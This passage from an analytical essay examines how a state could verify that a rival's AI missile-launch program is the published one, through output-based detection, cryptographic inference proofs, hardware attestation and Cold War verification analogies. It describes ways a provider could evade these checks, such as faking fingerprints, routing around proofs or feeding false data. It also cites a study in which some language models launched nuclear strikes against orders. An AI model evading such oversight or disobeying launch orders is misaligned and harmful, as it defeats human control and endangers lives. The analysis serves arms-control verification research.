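4. The verifier adds the random numbers from the seed to these scores. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have chosen.
5. Where the provider chose a different token, the verifier records how far its total fell short. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

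Honest replies matched the verifier's prediction for more than 98 percent of tokens. When rounding changes a choice, it is usually because two tokens were nearly tied, so the gap is small.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens from each model in each of nine configurations. They judged detection at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. After about 300 tokens, they could distinguish a heavily quantised copy from the real model almost perfectly. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method still worked when a provider adjusted the temperature to make a quantised copy's text look normal, a simple attack that defeated a test without the seed.

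On the 30-billion-weight model, when the honest runs came from different types of chip, the standard score could not reliably detect two small changes: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. Using the same chips and software as the provider solved this.

The method requires no extra computing from the provider, and the verifier can check a finished reply faster than the provider can write it. But it needs a lot of text, and a launch program might produce very little. If the program answers "hold" every day for ten years, a substitute that also answers "hold" would pass every check.

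Comparing the model's internal calculations gives more evidence per token. In another version of the method, the provider sends a compressed "fingerprint" of numbers from inside the model. With this fingerprint, two tokens are enough to detect heavy quantisation. An earlier fingerprint scheme, *TOPLOC*, uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and reported no missed changes or false alarms in its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for small changes and say *TOPLOC*'s fixed threshold fails to detect quantisation.

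A provider can also get around fingerprinting by producing a reply in any way it likes, running the text through the genuine model afterwards, and sending the resulting fingerprint. This makes no sense for a company trying to save money, because it still has to run the expensive model, but State A wouldn't mind the extra cost.

Recomputation also requires the verifier to have the model and its inputs. State A has published the model, but the inputs to a missile-command system would include secret intelligence. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of a state's declared work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak it, though they call this "a tall order".

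Comparing the hash of the running model with the hash of the published one works only if the two files are meant to be identical. If State A publishes full-precision weights and runs a quantised copy, the hashes will differ even if State A is honest. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that whoever makes the copy should sign a record of the inputs and software, so that a verifier can repeat the conversion. But different computers can produce slightly different copies, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Tampering might then escape detection if it affects fewer than about 0.02 to 0.2 percent of the weights, or 1.6 to 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. State B could avoid the problem by insisting that State A publish the exact file it runs.

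### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a calculation without repeating it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider then rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers.

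Most of these equations are sums with a huge number of terms. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, the provider answers with a short formula, and the remaining problem halves in size, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A provider who starts with a false total will almost certainly fail, because its answers must stay consistent with that total through challenges it can't predict. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table of correct answers.

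These proofs have become much faster. The table compares zkLLM, a system from 2024, with two systems from November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of the newer systems and gives figures for the other, FlashProve, which comes from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

| System | Model | Tokens processed per second | Proof size | Hides the weights |
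|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 44 | about 140 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion in use for each token | 111 | about 19 MB | Yes |

The three systems ran on different chips, so part of the improvement comes from better hardware. Generating a proof with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A military that makes a few important decisions a day could easily handle either overhead.

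Sable proves the calculation of a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. For one model, the two versions had the same first choice of next token 86.3 percent of the time. State A would therefore have to publish the whole-number version, and State B would have to test it.

FlashProve checks less of each reply. By default, a proof covers a single token and does not check whether the provider made its random choices properly. A reply that the provider cuts short also passes, which would be a serious flaw if "launch only after confirmation" were cut to "launch".

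Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the calculation, so it can miss an error elsewhere, and the chance of catching one depends on the size of the sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method commits to a 7-billion-weight model's calculation in about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one. The lightweight method gets this speed by assuming that different models' internal calculations are easy to tell apart, instead of relying on standard cryptographic assumptions.

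### Hardware attestation

Another approach is to have the chip report what it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how this "attestation" works on Nvidia GPUs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, to create another key for signing reports. A verifier checks that a chain of certificates links the signature to Nvidia, and that the measurements in the report match the approved versions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a separate report, signed by the main processor, on the software that processor loaded at launch.

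These reports identify the AI model only if the approved software also checks the model's weights. Cai and colleagues say a provider would need to offer verifiable measurements of both the software and the weights.

Attestation does not slow a model much. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on one GPU, with and without the protected mode that attestation relies on. With 64 requests at once, the protected mode reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 percent. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15 percent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites losses below 7 percent for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion weights.

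But these tests measured speed, so State B can't use them to estimate how often an attack on the chip would succeed. State A would also have physical access to the chips, which weakens attestation. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) note in *SAGE* that people have extracted secrets from hardware before. State B would have to trust the manufacturer too, which would be difficult if the manufacturer was one of State A's companies.

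### Why a tiny error bound is not enough

Solberg calculates an error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, or about 1 in 10³¹. This is roughly the chance that a false proof passes on any one attempt, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even if State A made a billion billion attempts, its chance of success would be about one in ten trillion, far below the 1 percent doubt that a 99 percent credence threshold allows.

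The two numbers measure different things, though. Sable proves that a committed model produced a particular reply from a particular prompt, while State B wants to know that State A's missiles will fire only after a confirmed attack. State A could break that promise without forging a proof:

- It could connect the missiles to a second system and never produce a proof for it.
- It could ignore the published program's answer.
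- It could feed the published program false data showing an attack. The program would then order a launch exactly as its rules require, and the proof would be valid.

A sensible cheater would choose one of these methods, because forging the proof is hopeless. Suppose State B starts out 50 percent sure that State A is complying, and thinks that a cheating State A would have a 90 percent chance of going around the proof and a 10 percent chance of trying to forge it. By Bayes' rule, a valid proof raises State B's confidence only to about 53 percent. A smaller error bound would make no difference. To reach 99 percent, State B would have to think that a cheating State A had only about a 1 percent chance of going around the proof.

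Another problem is that a proof of the launch order might arrive after the missiles had left. State A could build launchers that fire only on orders with a valid proof, but then State B would have to verify the launchers.

### How far the results carry over to military systems

Checking which model is running would be easier in some ways under a military agreement than in a commercial market. State A has already published its program, whereas customers of many commercial services have no trusted copy to compare with. The two states could also agree on the exact chips, software and settings, which would remove most of the legitimate variation that causes false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues note that on fixed hardware, suitable software can make every run identical, so a verifier could check for an exact match.

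Recomputing or proving a small program's decisions should also take far less computing than the figures above, and Baker and colleagues point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. If the program is ordinary code rather than a trained model, comparing files exactly is simpler still, and much of the work on language models is unnecessary.

The detection rates are harder to transfer to military systems. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model and query it as often as they like, but no military is likely to let a rival send test prompts to the system that controls its missiles. State B would have to rely on records that State A chose to hand over or equipment it agreed to install.

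The researchers also mostly studied providers who cut costs in fairly simple ways. Karvonen and colleagues argue that occasional spot checks are enough because a provider's systematic faults show up throughout its replies. But State A might have only one dishonest reply to hide and a government's resources to hide it with. State B should probably treat the published detection rates as upper limits, since none of these experiments tested the checks against a determined military.

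## Which standard current pledges and proposals on military AI could meet

Researchers who test commercial AI models can query them freely or get records from the companies that run them. None of the recent pledges between the United States and China gives either country that kind of access to the other's military AI.

### What the United States and China have pledged

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. An interviewer on a Lawfare podcast was not aware of President Trump having withdrawn from this understanding. The pledge covers only the final decision and does not limit the AI that might interpret the radar data on which a president acts.

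In 2026 the talks moved on to AI in general. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations. The Trump–Xi summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for it. In early November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

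Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI, and AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target. The other two cover only "major" actions, and Bessent did not say what counts as major.

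China's official account of the meeting, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026, in Chinese), is vaguer still. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Governments often leave things out of these accounts, so Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. But a rival would have no agreed text to check compliance against.

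| Pledge | What it covers | What it adds to a rival's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Discussion of AI risks and alerts about serious incidents | Whatever the other side chooses to report |
| Understanding described by Bessent, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI, or perhaps only major ones | Nothing announced so far |

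These pledges can't meet the effective standard, because a state that had secretly let an AI launch its missiles would be unlikely to report this through the incident channel. The channel could still help in an accident, for example if a faulty program moved missiles and the state wanted to explain quickly that no attack was coming. Lonergan therefore classes the September measures as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding) rather than arms control.

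Whether the pledges meet the adequate standard depends on how tempting it is to break them. A state that gains nothing by cheating has no reason to cheat, even if it could never be caught. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, now or later. If so, the 2024 pledge needs no verification. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) add that informal agreements, and even unspoken ones, have often worked. But a government that feared losing its missiles before its leaders could react would have a motive to let a machine decide whether to launch, and the pledges offer little protection against that.

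Human control is also harder to check than a published rule. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still "involved". The usual example of an officer who made a difference is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An inspector could confirm that a command post has a seat and a button for someone like Petrov, but not that the person there would ever overrule the computer.

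State A's published program at least gives State B something definite to compare with the program in the bunker. But if State A's missiles are nuclear and the AI can fire them without human approval, State A's policy would conflict with the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed. The United States or China could adopt State A's rule only if they added a human decision to it.

### How analysts apply the Cold War standards

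In a 2021 brief, Mittelsteadt takes Nitze's definition of effective verification as the goal for military AI, but thinks checks that fall short of it can still be worthwhile if they discourage cheating. The brief is mainly about drones, but its method could also apply to missile launchers.

No military will let foreign inspectors read all the software in a weapon. Mittelsteadt therefore divides the weapon into parts:

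- "Quarantine zones" stay secret, and inspectors assume that an AI may control anything inside them.
- "Verification zones" are open to inspectors and contain the parts that matter most, such as the firing mechanism.
- "Checkpoints" control which commands can enter a verification zone. A checkpoint might accept target coordinates from an AI but refuse an order to fire.

Inspectors then trace where a firing order can come from. If it can come only from a person's console, the AI can't fire the weapon. This would check the pledge Bessent described, although it wouldn't show whether the person at the console was paying attention. In State A's case, the checkpoint would have to accept launch orders only from the published program.

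To catch changes made after the inspectors leave, Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the weapon with a device that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result to an observer. The device is theoretical, and Mittelsteadt leaves engineers to work out whether it is practical.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends starting with "an initial, incomplete verification system", with enough legal authority that states can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. At first, such a system could at best meet the adequate standard. This advice is in tension with Baker's warning that weak monitoring gives states a reason to cheat before their rivals do. Both can be right if states rely little on the early system. State B could install monitoring devices while its missiles stay on alert, learn how the devices fail, fix them, and only then take the missiles off alert.

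Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American national laboratory, ask for more than either of these proposals in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that a rival needs to know whether a military AI will make catastrophic decisions, and that no existing method can show this. They cite war games in which language models escalated suddenly, and a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models in those studies are now old, and a war game is weak evidence of how a system built for military command would behave.

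But Fujimoto and Benz rightly distinguish identifying a model from predicting what it will do. If State A's program is a trained model, even a perfect deployment proof would show only that the published model is running. State B could still be wrong about how that model would behave in a real crisis. State A could avoid most of this problem by writing its launch rule as ordinary code, which State B's experts could read line by line.

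Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they advise AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking. They concede that this gets harder as the stakes rise, which is why American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. State B likewise can't ignore the possibility of a secret second launch system, but it can estimate how likely one is and how much damage it could do. If State B's advisers assume that the system exists, no evidence from State A will satisfy them.

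The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, rejects the comparison with nuclear treaties. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, so methods for counting and capping weapons do not apply (NIPP 2026). This is a fair objection to a treaty that would limit a country's AI as a whole. It is weaker against State A's commitment, which concerns one program with one job, but it still has some force because Cold War officials relied on counting when they decided which violations mattered.

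### When one altered rule is decisive

Harold Brown's "double bind" assumed that larger violations do more harm, which is true of hidden missiles but need not be true of software.

Suppose State A's published rule orders a launch only if its satellites *and* its radars both report an attack. In a tense week, each system has a 1 percent chance of reporting an attack that isn't happening, and the two make mistakes independently. The chance that both do so is:

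0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

Now suppose someone changes "and" to "or", so that a report from either system is enough. The chance of a launch by mistake becomes:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 2 percent

Changing one word has made an accidental war about 200 times as likely, and the change applies to every missile that the program controls. Even one of the smallest possible breaches can therefore matter, so State B can't ignore small changes the way Brown could.

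In one respect, though, State B is better off than Brown. Satellites were much better at finding large violations than small ones, whereas a hash changes completely even if someone alters only one word of the program. State B's main difficulty is being sure that the hash it sees comes from the program that controls the missiles. If it can be sure of that, it is as likely to notice a small change as a large one.

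A hash also can't distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one. State A and State B could try to define a significant change by its effects, for example as any change that alters a launch decision in at least one of a thousand imaginary crises they have agreed on. But State A could write a program that behaves correctly in all thousand and differently in a crisis outside the set.

It would be simpler to freeze the launch program and treat any unannounced change as a violation. State A would have to give, say, 30 days' notice of each update and publish the new code. The INF Treaty had a similar advantage because it banned a whole class of missiles, so even one was a violation. Under a freeze, however, State A would have to wait 30 days to fix even a dangerous bug unless the agreement made an exception for emergencies, which State A could abuse.

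Some proposals would monitor computing power instead of code. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. They may be right about systems that plan whole campaigns, but monitoring computing power is unlikely to help State B, because both versions of the launch rule above could run on a cheap laptop.

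### When a breach takes minutes

Brown also assumed that cheating was slow, which is why he could accept a year's gap in monitoring. For State B, a warning is timely only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time from the breach to the attack

Suppose State A can install a new program and launch within ten minutes. State B's sealed device reports the change within one minute, its leaders take five minutes to decide, and its crews need four hours to put the missiles back on alert. State B's missiles would be ready nearly four hours after State A could have launched, and a faster device would shorten that delay by at most one minute.

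The device therefore fails the effective standard in this case. It might still meet the adequate standard, because it may deter State A if nine minutes' warning lets State B protect its leaders or alert its submarines. But it won't deter State A if State A thinks nothing State B can do in that time would make a difference.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about agreements to declare large AI training runs in advance. If monitors discover a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is "information, not a warning". But monitors have some chance of noticing a large training run before it finishes, because it needs a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas State A's launch program involves much less that they could notice.

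### Three ways to make the problem easier

State A could choose a commitment that takes longer to break. Mittelsteadt points out that an AI can't control a part of a weapon it isn't physically connected to. Engineers call this separation an air gap. If State A disconnected the AI from all 200 of its launchers and had 20 crews, each able to reconnect one launcher a day, reconnecting the whole force would take ten days. After two days the crews would have reconnected 40 launchers, and inspectors who checked ten of the 200 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that had been reconnected.

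This restores both of Brown's assumptions, because the breach now takes time and grows with the number of launchers. Inspectors can also check cables, which they can see, instead of software. But State A presumably gave an AI command of its missiles so that they could respond quickly. An air gap slows that response, so State A is likely to accept one only if enough of its missiles would survive an attack to retaliate days later. An air gap also offers no protection if human crews can launch the missiles themselves.

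Another possibility is for the computers themselves to report continuously, which Daley recommends along with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results. This removes the gaps between inspections, though on its own it doesn't solve the problem of a ten-minute breach. A device that checks the code once an hour at a random moment has about a one in six chance of checking during a given ten-minute breach, while one that checks every minute would check about ten times.

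With continuous checks, State B must decide what to do when a device goes silent. If each of 200 devices breaks down once every five years, State B will lose contact with one about 40 times a year. State A could hide a real swap among these faults. If State B went back on alert every time, it would hardly ever be off alert. Putting two independent devices on each computer would help, because an honest State A would seldom lose both at once. The agreement could also set a deadline for State A to let inspectors in to repair a device, and define any further delay as a violation.

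State B can also arrange its forces so that it stays safe even if the proof fails, for example by keeping submarines that would survive a surprise attack. Even without a timely warning, the submarines might deny State A the benefit of a violation, as Nitze's definition requires. Monitoring can then be slower and less reliable and still be good enough.

This is probably the strongest of the three answers, because it doesn't depend on State A's cooperation. But it is expensive, and many countries have no such submarines. Submarines also wouldn't protect State B's cities if State A's altered program launched by mistake.

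State B would also need a way to respond to an alarm other than going back on alert, which only returns both countries to where they started. Daley proposes responses that escalate from extra inspections to suspending the two countries' access to each other's markets. For a less serious breach, such as an unannounced update that turns out to be harmless, this is much better than having to choose between ignoring it and abandoning the agreement. Suspending trade would also take away something State A had before the agreement, so State A would be penalized for cheating.

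### Telling two missiles apart

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. According to Fujimoto and Benz, experts developed a detector that distinguished them by measuring neutrons, particles that nuclear material gives off. Neutrons pass through the missile's container, and three warheads produce a different reading from one.

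This was close to an ideal check. The inspectors could check the missile's contents without opening it or taking the owner's word. The owner could not easily fake the reading, because it came from the warheads themselves. Any trained person with the same equipment could repeat the measurement, and it took little of the crew's time. It also revealed little that the inspectors didn't need to know.

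An inspector with a neutron detector could examine a missile from outside, but software can't be checked this way. A memory chip that holds the published program looks and weighs the same as one that holds an altered copy. A hash distinguishes the two, but a device connected to State A's computer has to read the memory and calculate it. State B has to trust that its device is reading the right memory and that State A isn't feeding it a copy of the published program.

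The size of missiles also helped inspectors. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, Americans stationed outside a Russian missile factory spent two decades X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. They could ignore anything smaller. Inspectors couldn't rely on size to find software, because State A could carry a complete launch program out of a building in someone's pocket.

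The faint radio signals that a computer gives off as it runs may be the closest software equivalent to a neutron reading. Mittelsteadt suggests recording these signals, called Van Eck radiation, with a monitor fixed to the weapon after an inspection. If the weapon later runs different code, the pattern might change. The monitor could work without reading the code, and State A would find the signals harder to fake than a report from its own software.

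The method would probably detect a completely different program more easily than a changed word. A computer running the "or" version of the launch rule would do almost the same work as one running the "and" version. The difference might show up only when one sensor reported an attack and the other did not, and by then the altered program would already be ordering a launch. Normal variation between machines would also cause false alarms unless State B calibrated the monitor on each machine.

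Interpretability research, which studies how a trained model reaches its answers, could one day help answer the separate question of how State A's AI would behave. Fujimoto and Benz think it has not yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

They also compare military AI with biological weapons. In their account, governments never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because private companies as well as governments do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. They expect AI to be even harder to verify. This seems right for AI in general but too pessimistic for State A's commitment, because one government controls the launch program, which runs at a limited number of sites and has no civilian use. State B doesn't need to monitor every AI company in State A, although it does need to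 worry about undeclared launch systems.

### Access that reassures can also expose

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. Sometimes the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give. Agreement is then impossible, even if both sides would prefer a verifiable deal. Lamberth and Scharre cite this argument to explain why states resist inspections.

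In Daley's summary, the problem is worst when a state can't see enough from outside and has to enter places where banned and permitted activities happen side by side. For example, an inspector who checks the launch computer in one of State A's command bunkers might also learn how orders reach the missiles, which cables matter most and how long the crews take to react. State B could use this to plan the surprise attack that State A fears.

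State A has already taken some of this risk by publishing its launch program. State B can study the code for weaknesses and might look for a way to attack that the program would not classify as an attack. State A would face less risk if it published only the hash and let a jointly trusted team read the code, but State B would then have to rely on the team's opinion that the rule is what State A says it is.

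A sealed device could reveal much less than an inspector, because it needs to send only "same" or "different". But its signals can still help an attacker. If State A's missiles are on trucks, a device that broadcasts from each truck will show State B where to aim. If the device goes silent during maintenance, State B can learn the maintenance schedule and attack when the most launchers are out of service. State A could reduce these risks by collecting the messages at one site and passing them on after a delay, but the delay would shorten State B's warning time.

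Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easy it is to tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and how closely the two are mixed. Missile silos are easy to verify by both measures, since they are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. Biotechnology is hard to verify because the same tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. State A's launch program falls in between, because it is easy to keep separate from civilian work but outsiders can't distinguish it from any other program.

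### Does AI make the exposure problem worse?

Daley argues that AI can turn this trade-off into a vicious circle. The argument is about monitoring large training runs, but it can be restated for State A and State B:

1. State A fears that State B's AI systems will find secrets in the monitoring data, so it hands over less.
2. State B becomes less sure that State A is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in State B point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
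4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes State A more afraid of spying.

AI strengthens the first step because it can combine pieces of data that look harmless on their own. The times when a device reports, satellite images and job advertisements might together show which bases are short of staff. State B can also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems, so State A has to consider what future AI could learn from it. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

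This is Daley's argument, not a finding, and there is no AI agreement yet to test it on. The dispute over nuclear test limits gives it mixed support. American officials demanded much greater accuracy once they had an instrument that seemed to provide it, which looks like the third step. But in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. That extra access helped end the dispute, so access can settle doubts as well as create demands for more.

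The third step also draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher. In Daley's account of it, measurements limit what people can reasonably claim, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the argument over hiding nuclear tests in huge cavities, for example, both sides used real science, but it did not settle how much risk was too much. Opponents of a test ban assumed that hiding tests would be fairly easy and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheater would risk if caught.

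State B's politicians could have the same argument about a secret second launch system, because nobody can prove that State A doesn't have one. A politician who opposes standing down can always describe another way State A could hide it, and it will often be hard to tell whether that politician has found a real flaw in the agreement or wants an excuse to block it.

One of Daley's two main suggestions for slowing the circle down is to design monitoring that separates the answer to the compliance question from everything else, a property the article calls "filterability". The neutron detector came close to having it. Daley would have experts test how much a device reveals when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data, and would let the inspected state see what the device has collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody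 has shown that the method works against a hostile government. A same-or-different signal from a launch computer should be easier to filter than the records of a whole data centre.

The other suggestion is to have a trusted panel test doubters' claims. The panel would agree in advance on how a cheater might behave, try to cheat in those ways, and publish its success rate but keep its methods secret. If State B's politicians then claimed that State A could easily swap the program without the device detecting it, they would have to explain why the panel had managed it only twice in a hundred attempts. They could still reply, perhaps correctly, that State A is better at cheating than the panel.

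Both kinds of test can begin before any treaty exists. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and wants short rounds of testing, which could start unofficially. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to begin now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. State A and State B could start with a spare, disconnected computer running a harmless program. Each side would try to change the program without the other's device detecting it. Neither would have to show the other a real launcher.
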